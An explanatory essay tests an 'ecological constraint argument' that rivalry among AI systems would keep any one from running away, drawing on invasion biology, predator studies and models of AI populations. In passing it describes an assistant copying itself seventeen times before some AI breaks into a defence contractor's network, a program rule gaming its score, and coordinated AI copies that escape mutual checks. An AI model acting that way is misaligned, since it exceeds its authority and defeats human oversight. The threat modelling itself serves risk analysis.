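# Ecological analogies for AI risk: do ecosystems restrain runaway species, and would technological systems do the same?

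## What does it mean to treat AI systems as an ecosystem?

Ecological analogies for AI risk use what biologists know about populations of living things to predict how large numbers of artificial intelligence systems would behave. For example, *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. But different analogies lead to different predictions. In an old rainforest, every tree scatters thousands of seeds, yet no tree species takes over the forest. On the Pacific island of Guam, the brown tree snake arrived by accident and wiped out most of the native forest birds. People who expect a world of many AI systems to stay within limits have something like the forest in mind, while those who fear that AI would escape its limits and damage the world it depends on are thinking of the snake.

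### The constraint argument

The hopeful position is an argument with four premises. Call it the constraint argument.

1. Mature ecosystems, meaning long-established communities whose species have lived together for many generations, hold each species below the level at which it would wreck the community.
2. Known mechanisms do this: limited resources, competitors, enemies such as predators and diseases, and the defences that species have evolved against one another.
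3. A world of many AI systems would contain counterparts of these mechanisms, strong enough and fast enough to work.
4. The resulting limit would leave the host environment intact. The host environment is whatever AI systems depend on and could damage: human society, its infrastructure and the biosphere.

If all this is right, no AI system will become a runaway species, meaning one that greatly alters or damages its community before anything checks its growth. The argument fails if any premise is false.

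These claims need different kinds of evidence. Ecologists can test claims about living species by studying forests, lakes and islands. Fieldwork cannot show that software faces comparable restraints, so evidence for that has to come from computer networks, markets and mathematical models. The claim about the host environment needs separate evidence, because a population can stop growing after it has done its damage. Duckweed stops spreading once it covers a pond's surface, but by then the plants and fish underneath have lost much of their light and oxygen.

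Engineers who tried to build software modelled on ecosystems noticed a related problem. Briscoe and Sadedin (2007), in *Natural Science Paradigms*, considered populations of software agents that evolve to provide services to businesses. They warned that if the system's internal dynamics dominate, the agents may become good at surviving inside it but useless to anyone outside. They also warned that such a system can work well for a long time and then suddenly shift into a worse state.

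Guam is a less direct counterexample than it looks, because the first premise is about species with a long shared history, and the snake had no such history with the birds. Ecologists' findings about old forests are therefore consistent with their findings about Guam. The two camps disagree mostly about whether AI systems would resemble long-established species or newcomers. AI systems are plainly newcomers to human society, so optimists have to argue that they would arrive in large numbers and in many kinds, and would therefore compete with one another from the start.

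### Growth, limits and neighbours

Bacteria in warm milk grow exponentially: the more there are, the more new ones appear each hour. If N is the number of individuals and r is the growth rate per individual, the population changes at the rate dN/dt = rN. Nothing in that equation ever slows the growth down. The standard correction is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the population size that the available resources can sustain. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the term falls to zero, and above K it is negative and the population shrinks. With r at 0.5 a year and K at 1,000, the growth rates are as follows.

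| Population (N) | Growth per year without a limit | Growth per year with K = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 500 | 250 | 125 |
| 900 | 450 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 600 | −120 |

If both populations start with 10 individuals, the unlimited one has more than 1,480 after ten years and more than 220,000 after twenty, while the limited one has about 600 and then just under 1,000. For the first few years, an observer would have trouble telling them apart.

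The bracketed term is the simplest case of density dependence, a change in a population's growth rate as the population becomes more crowded. The equation treats K as fixed, which is a weak assumption for technology. If computing power limits AI systems, every new data centre raises K, and AI systems that earn money or do engineering can help build data centres. Some models of AI populations leave out this limit. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines when a population of misaligned agents would take off, and assumes that computing power and other resources do not become scarce over the range it covers.

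A species' niche is the set of resources and conditions it needs, together with its own effects on them, which can be large. Beavers build dams and earthworms alter soil chemistry, and both then live in the surroundings they have changed. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI coding agents, which reshape the codebases they later work on.

Species also affect each other. Lettuces and weeds compete for water and light. Ladybirds are predators of aphids. Bees and flowers are mutualists, since the bee gets nectar and the flower gets pollinated. Some species, which ecologists call keystone species, have a large effect on their community relative to their abundance. One family of beavers, for example, can turn a stream into a pond and so change which fish, insects and plants live there. This complicates the constraint argument, because limiting a species'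 numbers does not necessarily limit its influence.

Communities also change with age. In an abandoned field, weeds come first, then shrubs, then quick-growing trees such as birch, and after a century or more the slow, shade-tolerant trees of an old wood. This sequence is called succession, and a mature ecosystem is a community in its late stages. In *Digital Ecosystems*, Briscoe (2009) wanted to give software the robustness that people attribute to mature ecosystems. Because succession is slow, much of his work went into ways of speeding up the digital equivalent. Anyone who expects AI systems to settle into a mature community also has to consider how long that would take.

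A native species is one that reached its region without human help. People have introduced thousands of species to new regions, and most of them do little harm. Tomatoes, for example, rarely spread beyond gardens in England. An invasive species is an introduced species that spreads and does damage, as rabbits did in Australia.

### What would count as one AI system?

Ecologists can count deer because they know what one deer is, but it is less clear what counts as one AI system. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of around 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Each trunk can reasonably be called an individual, since felling one leaves the others standing, but so can the whole grove. Similarly, Kulveit argues, the individual AI could be a single conversation, the trained model behind millions of conversations,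 a family of successive models under one name, or even the whole collection of AI systems that companies have trained in similar ways. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses work by other researchers who distinguish six candidates, including a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the character that a model presents to users.

Researchers who want to write a growth equation for AI have to choose what counts as one individual. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a fixed quantity of compute, or processing capacity, just enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several individuals. Their closest equivalent to a species is a lineage, such as a model family, whose members share an inherited way of behaving. The habitat includes markets, energy and hardware supply, law, and the human population. One generation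 is a cycle of training and deployment, so between 25 and 120 AI generations fit into a human one. Crawley and Tanaka instead count active AI systems that can help to add further active systems. They exclude copies of a model that nobody is running, and they count a controller and its subagents as one unit if they act as one.

These definitions can give population counts that differ by orders of magnitude. In September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Counting by compute gives a population in the thousands at least. Crawley and Tanaka's rule would count all the agents as one individual if a single controller was directing them.

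The choice also changes what a model predicts. Suppose that each generation is good or bad with equal probability, and that every member of a lineage can play safe or take a risk. Playing safe always leaves one successor, while taking the risk leaves three in a good generation and none in a bad one. If members choose independently, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has three quarters of its members playing safe and one quarter taking the risk. It multiplies by 1.5 in a good generation and by 0.75 in a bad one, so it grows by 12.5 per cent over one of each. Now suppose that the payoffs are the same but all members make the same choice together. A lineage that sometimes takes the risk will eventually do so in a bad generation and vanish, so only the lineage that always plays safe survives, and it never grows. Lo and Zhao show more generally that a mixture of behaviours can win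 when the members of a type act independently, but a pure strategy almost always wins when they act as one.

In the constraint argument, the number of rivals depends on what counts as one unit. If a million running copies of one model share goals and coordinate, they are closer to a single organism than to a million competitors, and they do not restrain one another. Kulveit illustrates this by asking readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the hands fence. It is hard to turn this into a real fight because the same brain controls both hands. He argues that plans for AI systems to check one another depend on identifying the players correctly.

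Even if no model family dominates the others, AI systems could together displace what was there before. A pasture that replaced a forest may contain twenty kinds of grass, none of them dominant. Kulveit gives the example of the European colonisation of other continents, in which settlers and traders transformed whole societies, often without a common plan. Rivalry among AI systems would support the claim that each has limits, but not by itself the claim that the host environment survives.

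Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents will need money, energy and above all compute whatever their goals are, and that these needs constrain them. Systems that depend on having users also need human attention. The limit set by chips and electricity rises as companies build more, but the supply of attention can hardly grow, since there are only so many people and so many waking hours. Attention is therefore a firm limit, but a population of AI systems that reached it would be using up all the attention people have, and few people would consider human society intact at that point.

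Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, raise a practical problem with counting AI actors. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, after which some AI in the resulting tangle of systems breaks into a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the assistant was one actor or eighteen. They propose creating the unit by law, as a company that humans own and AI systems run. The company would hold its own money and compute, and could lose them in court. Companies that let disloyal AI systems waste their resources would go broke, leaving those with coherent goals. Under this proposal, the competing individual would be a company, partly designed by legislators.

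### Earlier uses of the comparison

The comparison is nearly as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist, signed "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. He wrote that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things, and he expected watches to drive clocks to extinction. He predicted that machines would eventually rule the earth but would probably treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people as people need animals. Machines relied on humans to feed them, repair them and, above all, reproduce them. Butler added that this dependence might end if machines ever developed reproductive organs of their own, and he closed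 by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter is partly satirical, but it contains an early version of the claim that a powerful newcomer would spare its host as long as it needed the host.

Computer scientists took up the idea once they had networks to apply it to. Bernardo Huberman's collection *The Ecology of Computation* (1988) dealt with systems that had no central scheduler, in which programs moved between machines and made local decisions on late and imperfect information. One of its chapters, Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), defines an ecosystem as any set of evolving, interacting entities that operate within a framework of rules, and argues that those rules determine how the entities evolve. Animals can take what they need by force, so predators and prey evolve ever better "teeth and armor". Trees compete too, putting energy into trunks to reach light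 that their neighbours would otherwise get. In an idealised market nobody can seize anything, and trade connects one niche to the next. Miller and Drexler therefore recommended markets over nature as a model for computing. They also described a parasite in EURISKO, a program in which rules of thumb competed for processing time. One rule reached the top score by listing itself as a creator of other rules that scored well. Their remedy was a currency that programs could earn and spend but not create. Three decades later Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, proposed studying AI systems much as biologists study animals, including their ecology. They suggested that attacks on AI systems and the defences that developers build in reply may follow the dynamics of predators and prey. They also described limits to the analogy. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single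 event, whereas an algorithm has a designer with a purpose. Patents and privacy law can stop an algorithm from spreading, and one change to the software of a driverless car can reach millions of other cars at once. Neither a mutation nor a defence has ever spread through a forest that quickly.

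## Do mature ecosystems stop any one species from taking over?

Two influential 20th-century ecologists held views close to the first two premises of the constraint argument. Charles Elton, an English zoologist, argued in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958) that communities with few species are easier to invade and more prone to sudden outbreaks than communities with many. His evidence was mostly circumstantial. Introduced animals had done great harm on oceanic islands, which have few native species. Insect pests multiplied in orchards and single-crop fields but seemed not to in tropical rainforest. Elton thought that in a community with many species, any species that became unusually common would soon attract enemies already living nearby.

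Eugene Odum linked an ecosystem's stability to its age. In *The Strategy of Ecosystem Development* (1969), he described succession as an orderly process that ends in a stable ecosystem. Plants in a newly abandoned field capture more energy than the community uses, so living matter builds up, and species that reproduce quickly do best. In an old forest, production and consumption roughly balance. Odum listed 24 such trends. He expected mature ecosystems to hold on to their nutrients, contain more mutualism and better resist outside disturbance.

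Both claims drew on the much older idea of a balance of nature. Simberloff (2014), in *The "Balance of Nature"*, traces it to ancient Greece, where Herodotus asked how each kind of animal kept up its numbers when some ate others. He answered that the gods had made predators breed more slowly than their prey. Elton himself had written in 1930 that no such balance existed, because the numbers of wild animals vary all the time. In the 1950s the Australian ecologists Herbert Andrewartha and Charles Birch argued that weather often affects insect numbers more than rivals or enemies do. *Modernizing thermal discharge assessments for the 21st century*, a review of American rules on warm water from power stations, recounts how Paul Ehrlich and Birch later attacked the concept of a balanced community. The definitions in those rules still reflect that concept.

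Ehrlich and Birch argued that we can't conclude that something regulates species just because they have lasted for thousands of generations without overrunning the earth. Populations that fluctuate with the weather can also stay within bounds for a long time, and species that ruined their surroundings may have died out, leaving them missing from the species we see today. In 1972 the theorist Robert May added a mathematical difficulty by showing that randomly assembled model communities become less stable as species are added.

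Fossil pollen weakened the idea that the species in mature communities have lived together since ancient times. Margaret Davis showed that the tree species of eastern North America spread north separately after the last ice age, and that chestnut reached Connecticut only about 2,000 years ago, which is a few dozen generations for a long-lived tree.

Some of Odum's trends do appear in long records. Meiners, Cadenasso and Pickett (2004) used data from ten abandoned fields in New Jersey, where ecologists have surveyed 48 one-square-metre plots per field since farming stopped. As the fields aged, introduced species made up a smaller share of the species present. But the number of species per field also rose, so part of this decline may reflect natives arriving rather than introduced plants leaving. Introduced plants still typically covered more than half of the ground.

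### Crowding and competition

The simplest restraint is crowding, which the logistic equation includes. Birch seedlings packed onto bare soil shade one another and compete for water, and most die.

Rivals add to the crowding. The usual way to describe this extends the equation to two species:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K)

The number a measures how much one individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more individual of species 1. A matching equation, with its own number b, describes the growth of species 2. Suppose K is 1,000 for both species.

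- If a and b are both 0.5, the two species settle at about 667 each, a third fewer than either would have alone.
- If a is 0.5 and b is 1.5, species 1 drives out species 2 from any starting point and then rises to 1,000.
- If a and b are both 1.5, one species drives out the other, and a head start can decide which.

Competition restrains a strong species only while it and its rivals live differently enough that each limits itself more than it limits the others. Otherwise, one species eliminates the other, which is called competitive exclusion, and the winner no longer faces that rival. Among plants that need the same scarce nutrient, for example, the winner is often the species that can survive on the least of it, because it reduces the nutrient in the soil to a level too low for the others. In *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2018)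 found that in laboratory bacteria, how different a newcomer's niche was and how strong a competitor it was overall together determined whether it got in and how it affected the residents.

The second premise includes competitors among the restraints, which is reasonable as long as no species can outcompete all the others. If one can, something other than competition has to keep it from taking over.

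### Predators

A predator can stop one species from taking over if it feeds heavily on the species that would otherwise dominate. In the classic experiment, described in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, Paine (1966) worked at Mukkaw Bay on the coast of Washington State. From June 1963 he kept the sea star *Pisaster ochraceus* off a stretch of rocky shore eight metres long and two metres high, and left an adjacent stretch alone. By September one species of barnacle had covered 60 to 80 per cent of the available space. By the following June, mussels and goose barnacles were crowding out those barnacles. Most of the algae were disappearing for lack of anywhere to attach, and the chitons and larger limpets, which graze on the rock, had moved away. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while the adjacent stretch looked the same as before.

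Space is the limiting resource on such a shore, and mussels are the best at holding it. A sea star removes 20 to 60 barnacles at once, which opens patches where other species can settle. After the sea stars were gone, the density of a second predator, a small whelk, rose 10- to 20-fold, but diversity did not recover. A whelk bores into one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell on the rock, so even many whelks clear little space.

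This was hard to reconcile with the ecologist Ramón Margalef's 1958 proposal that succession brings complexity. Without the predator, succession in Paine's plot led towards a bed of mussels. The predator had kept the shore varied by interrupting that process. Paine coined the term "keystone species" in a follow-up note in 1969, and *Pisaster* became the standard example.

Paine later remembered his 1966 paper as "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor", according to *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016). The experiment took up a single page and used one cleared stretch of shore. Lafferty and Suchanek's main point is that Paine counted only the species that occupy the rock itself, while a mature mussel bed is also a habitat for more than 300 species, which live on the shells, in the mud beneath them and in the gaps between. On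 nearby Tatoosh Island, places where sea stars keep the mussels out have about 45 species altogether. Paine's count makes the mussel look like a runaway species that a predator holds in check, but if the species living in the mussel bed are included, the mussel's takeover makes the shore several times richer in species. Any test of whether a species has wrecked a community therefore depends on which species are counted as part of it.

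The question is harder to settle on land, because researchers can't remove wolves from one hillside and keep them on the next. The US government released 31 wolves in Yellowstone National Park in 1995 and 1996, about seventy years after hunters had eliminated the last packs. The northern elk herd fell from about 19,000 in the mid-1990s to about 4,000 in 2013, and willows and aspens grew taller along some streams. But grizzly bears and cougars also increased in those years, hunters outside the park shot many elk, and there was a drought, so it is hard to tell how much the wolves contributed. Many textbooks and documentaries nevertheless present the changes as a trophic cascade, an effect that travels down a food chain, in which more wolves led to fewer elk and more willow.

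William Ripple and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, reported that the volume of streamside willow crowns grew by about 1,500 per cent between 2001 and 2020, and ranked this among the stronger trophic cascades on record. Daniel MacNulty and colleagues published a rebuttal the same year. They objected that Ripple's team had calculated crown volume from willow height, which made the analysis circular, and had used a formula that did not suit shrubs misshapen by browsing. Many of the plots that Ripple's team compared were also not the same plots in both years.

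Thompson Hobbs and colleagues (2024) had better evidence on the cause because they ran an experiment, reported in *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?* From 2001 they fenced elk out of some willow plots and built small dams in the streams, as beavers would, leaving plots with a fence, a dam, both or neither. Over two decades, willows did best in the plots with both. Under ordinary conditions most stayed short, whether or not wolves were present. They think the valley shifted into a different state during the long absence of predators, as elk ate the willows, the beavers lost their food and left, the streams cut deeper into their beds, and the water table sank out of reach of the roots. If so, bringing the predator back does not reverse these changes.

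On balance, the evidence favors a weak cascade over a dramatic one. Ecologists took about thirty years to reach even this tentative conclusion, in one of the most closely studied parks in the world.

### Specialised enemies

*Pisaster* eats many kinds of prey. Daniel Janzen in 1970 and Joseph Connell in 1971 proposed that tropical forests owe their variety to enemies with narrower tastes. Connell drew on Paine's result, as Lafferty and Suchanek note. The Janzen-Connell hypothesis works like this:

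1. Most of a tree's seeds fall close to it.
2. Beetles, fungi and other enemies that specialise in that species build up around the tree.
3. They kill most of the seeds and seedlings nearby, so the few that travel further have a better chance.
4. Seedlings of other species can grow in the space, since those enemies do not harm them.

Seedlings are safer in places far from adults of their own species. A rare species has plenty of these places, but as it becomes common, fewer remain and a larger share of its seedlings die. The restraint therefore gets stronger as any species spreads, and the constraint argument depends on this.

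Part of this has good experimental support. Robert Bagchi and colleagues treated plots of rainforest in Belize with fungicide or insecticide and reported in 2014 that suppressing fungi with fungicide made the seedlings less diverse. It is less clear how strongly this effect determines which species are common as adult trees. Lisa Hülsmann and colleagues (2024) compared tree deaths at 23 forest sites around the world and found that, in the tropics, rare species suffered most from having neighbours of their own species. One reading is that common species became common because they tolerate crowding by their own kind. If so, the mechanism is weakest on the species most likely to take over.

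### Do residents keep newcomers out?

The species discussed so far already lived together. Ecologists have also tested, in several ways, whether resident species can keep out a newcomer or limit its numbers, an ability they call biotic resistance.

Kennedy, Naeem and colleagues (2002), in *Biodiversity as a barrier to ecological invasion*, studied 147 grassland plots in Minnesota, each three metres square. Researchers had sown each plot with between 1 and 24 species, chosen at random, and weeded the plots for three years. They then stopped weeding part of each plot, and seeds blew in from the surrounding weedy fields. Over two summers the team mapped about 53,000 plants, including 13,000 invaders. Introduced plants covered 91 per cent less ground in the 24-species plots than in the single-species plots in the first year, and 96 per cent less in the second. The 24-species plots also had fewer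 introduced plants, and the largest of these were smaller.

The maps also indicate how this happened. Plots with more species had more plants around any given point, and invaders tended to come up where plants were least crowded. An invader with many neighbours seldom grew large. Even among the plots with all 24 species, those with more crowded neighbourhoods had fewer invaders. Because the number of species in each plot was assigned at random, differences in soil or distance from the seed source cannot explain the result. However, the communities were only a few years old, so the experiment tested the effect of diversity, not maturity.

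Surveys of whole regions give the opposite correlation, since places with many native plants tend to have many introduced ones as well. Jason Fridley and colleagues (2007) called this the invasion paradox. In plots of a few square metres the relationship is often negative, while in areas larger than about a square kilometre it is nearly always positive. An invented example shows how both can be true:

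| Plot | Native species | Introduced species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandy district, plot A | 4 | 3 |
| Sandy district, plot B | 8 | 1 |
| Fertile valley, plot C | 12 | 9 |
| Fertile valley, plot D | 16 | 7 |

Within each district, the plot with more native species has fewer introduced ones. But the valley averages 14 native and 8 introduced species, against 6 and 2 in the sandy district, because good soil suits both groups. Fridley and colleagues also warned that a square metre has room for only so many plants, so small plots with more native species can have fewer introduced ones simply because space is limited. They still expected a place that loses native species to become easier to invade.

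Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, pooled the published experiments on plants. Resident competitors considerably reduced the success of invaders, and resident herbivores reduced it just as much. But they found little evidence that residents ever repelled an invasion completely. They concluded that communities rarely resist invasion but do limit how abundant an invader becomes once it is established.

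Whether herbivores restrain an introduced plant depends partly on whether they are native themselves. Parker, Burkepile and Hay (2006), in *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions*, combined 63 field experiments on more than 100 introduced plants. Native herbivores suppressed the introduced plants, whereas introduced herbivores helped them spread. Parker and colleagues think that plants are most vulnerable to animals they have never had to evolve defences against. An introduced plant meets many such animals in an intact community. Where people have replaced the native grazers with cattle or goats, the introduced plant may have evolved alongside those animals while the native plants did not.

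The largest test is *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions* (Delavaux, Crowther and colleagues, 2023), which used records from 471,888 forest plots around the world. At least one introduced species was present in 4.9 per cent of them. Closeness to a shipping port predicted whether a plot had been invaded better than native tree diversity did. Among invaded plots, native diversity better predicted how severe the invasion was, and more diverse plots had milder invasions. So human activity largely determines where introduced trees arrive, and native diversity then has some influence on how far they spread.

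Native diversity may not have much influence on whether a species takes over. For invaded plots, the models of Delavaux and colleagues accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the variation in the share of species that were introduced, but only 7 to 14 per cent of the variation in those species' share of total trunk area, which is the better measure of a takeover. Tropical plots were also invaded about three times as often as temperate ones, despite their diversity. The study is observational, so invaders might have reduced native diversity rather than diversity limiting the invaders. Delavaux and colleagues checked this on plots measured both before and after an invasion, and estimated that it could explain at most about a tenth of the apparent resistance.

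Experiments on bacteria can be controlled much more tightly. Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, took random sets of 20 strains from a library of 80, grew each set for six days, added a strain from outside the set and waited six more days. They counted an invasion as successful if the new strain made up more than 0.08 per cent of the final community, which is far short of taking over. Only 9 of 121 attempts succeeded, eight in communities whose composition kept fluctuating and one in a community that had stabilized. Contrary to Elton, communities with more surviving strains were easier to invade, because the fluctuating communities were also more diverse.

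Hu and colleagues then weakened the interactions between strains by giving them less glucose and urea, which bacteria turn into acids and alkalis that harm their neighbours. The success rate of invasions rose from 7 to 56 per cent, and to 85 per cent when they also started with 12 strains instead of 20. Starting with more strains thus made communities both more diverse and more resistant, whereas weaker interactions and fluctuation went with more diversity but less resistance. Across all the conditions, the fraction of the original strains that had survived predicted an outsider's chances better than diversity did. If half of them had survived the first six days, an outsider's chances were also about a half, since it faced much the same test. Where interactions were strong, outsiders did somewhat worse because the residents had a head start, as in the case above where a and b are both 1.5.

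Where interactions were strong, the invaders that succeeded replaced or removed more of the resident strains, changing 53 per cent of the species list on average, against 39 per cent where interactions were weak. A community that is hard to enter can therefore be disrupted more by the rare newcomer that succeeds. Growth rate alone did not predict which newcomers would succeed. The fastest-growing outsider succeeded in 2 of 37 attempts.

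Ye, Shalev and Ratzke (2025), in *Biotic resistance predictably shifts microbial invasion regimes*, tracked microbes in the laboratory spreading into territory that others already held, and found that sufficiently strong resistance stopped the advance altogether. Few experiments have dealt directly with shared history, which distinguishes a mature ecosystem from a merely diverse one. *Microbial invasion of a toxic medium is facilitated by a resident community* describes one that did, and its result favours the first premise. The residents at first helped a newcomer establish itself, but they hindered it once they had evolved together. The experiment used one small system of bacteria, and nobody knows how far its result applies to forests.

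### What is left of the first premise

Old communities without newcomers also have dominant species. In parts of the Congo basin, one tree, *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei*, makes up most of the canopy in forest that people have never cleared, beside forest of mixed species. Hans ter Steege and colleagues estimated in 2013 that 227 of the Amazon's roughly 16,000 tree species account for half of its trees. Some native species also do severe damage from time to time. The spruce budworm, a North American moth, breaks out every thirty or forty years in the fir and spruce forests of eastern Canada, and mature fir suffers most. Natural enemies and starvation end each outbreak, but by then the caterpillars may have killed trees across millions of hectares.

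The first premise, that mature ecosystems stop every species from taking over, is false. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that in most long-established communities, limited resources, competitors and enemies usually keep most species well below the numbers they could otherwise reach. Resident species also usually reduce the abundance of newcomers, but they don't reliably keep them out.

The second premise is better supported. The mechanisms it names are all real, though competition can produce a dominant species as well as restrain one. How well they work depends on which species are present, and sometimes on a single predator, so an ecosystem's being old or having many species doesn't guarantee that they will work. Restraining most species is not enough for the constraint argument, because a single runaway species would defeat its conclusion.

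## How do some species escape control, and what stops them in the end?

The best-known estimate of how many introduced species do harm is the tens rule, which Mark Williamson and K. C. Brown drew from British records in 1986. By this rule, about one in ten imported species gets into the wild, about one in ten of those becomes established (breeds there without help), and about one in ten of those becomes a pest.

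The tens rule has done badly in tests. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) found that only 28 per cent of 74 tests supported it, counting a result as support if between 5 and 20 per cent of species passed the step being tested. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) found that about half of the vertebrates moved between the two continents established themselves and about half of those then spread, so about 1 in 4 became invaders. At that rate, a region has about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one invader after eight introductions, compared with about 230 under the tens rule, which gives each introduced species a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an invader.

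Plants fall somewhere between. Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley examined more than 12,000 species and found that, on average, 17 to 25 per cent of established plants become invasive, according to *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, the American research centre they work with. The figure was as high as 33 per cent on tropical islands and as low as 7.2 per cent on some mainlands. Low rates may also be partly due to recent arrival. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, followed 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii since 1840. Only 5.3 per cent had established themselves in the wild, but the share was 31 per cent among those introduced more than 80 years earlier.

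The fullest count comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 37,000 established alien species, with about 200 new ones a year. Studies have documented harm from more than 3,500 of them, a little under a tenth. This is a minimum, because nobody has looked for harm from many of the others. The documented share ranges from 6 per cent of plants to 22 per cent of invertebrates.

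This small minority has contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and is the only known cause of 16 per cent. Of the extinctions in which invaders were a major cause, 90 per cent happened on islands. Roy and colleagues estimate that invasions cost more than $423 billion in 2019, which they consider a gross underestimate, and attribute 92 per cent of the cost to damage and the rest to management. A typical newcomer is unlikely to do serious harm, but the risk to a region grows as it keeps receiving newcomers.

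### Leaving enemies behind

A species that arrives somewhere new without the predators, parasites and diseases of its home range may do better than it did at home, an effect ecologists call enemy release. One of the clearest cases is *Clidemia hirta*, a tropical American shrub that grows mostly in the open in Costa Rica but has also invaded shaded forest in Hawaii. Saara DeWalt and colleagues planted it in both habitats in both places and sprayed some plants with insecticide, fungicide or both. They reported in 2004 that survival in the Costa Rican forest rose by 12 per cent with insecticide, 19 per cent with fungicide and 41 per cent with both. In Hawaii the sprays made almost no difference to survival, as one would expect if the important enemies were missing.

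Enemy release has a mixed record as a general explanation. Jeschke and colleagues found that 54 per cent of 106 tests supported it, a higher share than for the tens rule. A newcomer that has lost its old enemies may still meet new ones, and the old ones may never have limited it at home.

### Prey without defences

The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War. The population had at most ten founders, and perhaps only one pregnant female (*Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*). By the 1980s the snakes had occupied every land habitat on the island and reached densities above 50 per hectare (*Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals and consequences for management*). Guam's birds had evolved without tree-climbing snakes and had no effective defence against a predator that took eggs, chicks and roosting adults at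 night.

The snakes also ate lizards and rodents, including introduced species that breed quickly, so their numbers stayed high while the last birds disappeared. If they had depended on birds alone, they might have starved as the birds grew scarce, leaving a few birds to recover. The Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, is extinct. On Guam, the Micronesian starling survives in one small population on an air force base where people trap the snakes.

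The damage also extended to trees. Guam's limestone forest has about 45 native tree species, and mainly birds carry the seeds of around 70 per cent of them, according to *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*. In Hawaii and New Zealand, introduced birds have partly taken over seed dispersal from lost native ones, but *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service* notes that this has not happened on Guam.

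### A predator in a species-rich lake

Such collapses also happen in ecosystems with many species, not just on islands with few, which complicates the constraint argument. Lake Victoria in East Africa had more than 500 species of cichlids, small fish that had evolved into algae scrapers, snail crushers, insect eaters and hunters of other fish. In the 1950s and early 1960s, people introduced Nile perch, a predator that can grow to over 100 kilograms, to improve the fishery.

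The perch stayed rare for about twenty years, until their numbers exploded around 1980. Cichlids had made up about 80 per cent of the weight of bottom-living fish in surveys a decade earlier, but by the late 1980s they had almost vanished from trawls in much of the lake. Frans Witte and colleagues estimated in 1992 that some 200 species had disappeared or were close to disappearing. The perch survived by eating shrimps and their own young.

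The long delay suggests that the resident species did resist the perch for a while. Kees Goudswaard and colleagues proposed in 2008 that cichlids had eaten young perch or competed with them, until fishing and adult perch reduced the cichlids' numbers and the young perch began to survive. Runoff from farms and towns also contributed to the loss of cichlid species. It fed algae, which used up oxygen in deep water and made the lake murkier, so female cichlids that choose mates by colour had trouble telling species apart. It is still uncertain how many species each cause eliminated.

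### Do parasites spare their hosts?

According to an old saying, a successful parasite does not exterminate its host, because it would then die out too. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) explains when this should be true. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 frogs, each frog with a deadly infection passes it to four others before dying. If frogs meet less often as they become scarcer, a sick frog infects only two others when 500 are left and one when 250 are left. Below that number the disease fades. Frogs that are already sick keep infecting others for a time, so the population falls well below 250, but in the simplest model about 20 frogs survive.

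This reasoning fails in three cases. Another species may carry the infection without suffering much, and keep infecting the vulnerable one however rare it becomes. Transmission may not depend on crowding, as with sexually transmitted infections, so each sick animal still infects four others when only 50 remain. And a population of 20 can die out through bad luck, such as a dry summer.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which causes a fatal skin disease in amphibians, meets the first condition easily. It came from Asia, probably the Korean peninsula, and the amphibian trade spread it around the world to frogs that had never encountered it. Tadpoles and more tolerant frog species carry it, and its spores swim through water. The fungus killed more than 85 per cent of the mountain chickens, a species of large frog, on the Caribbean island of Dominica in under 18 months, according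 to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*.

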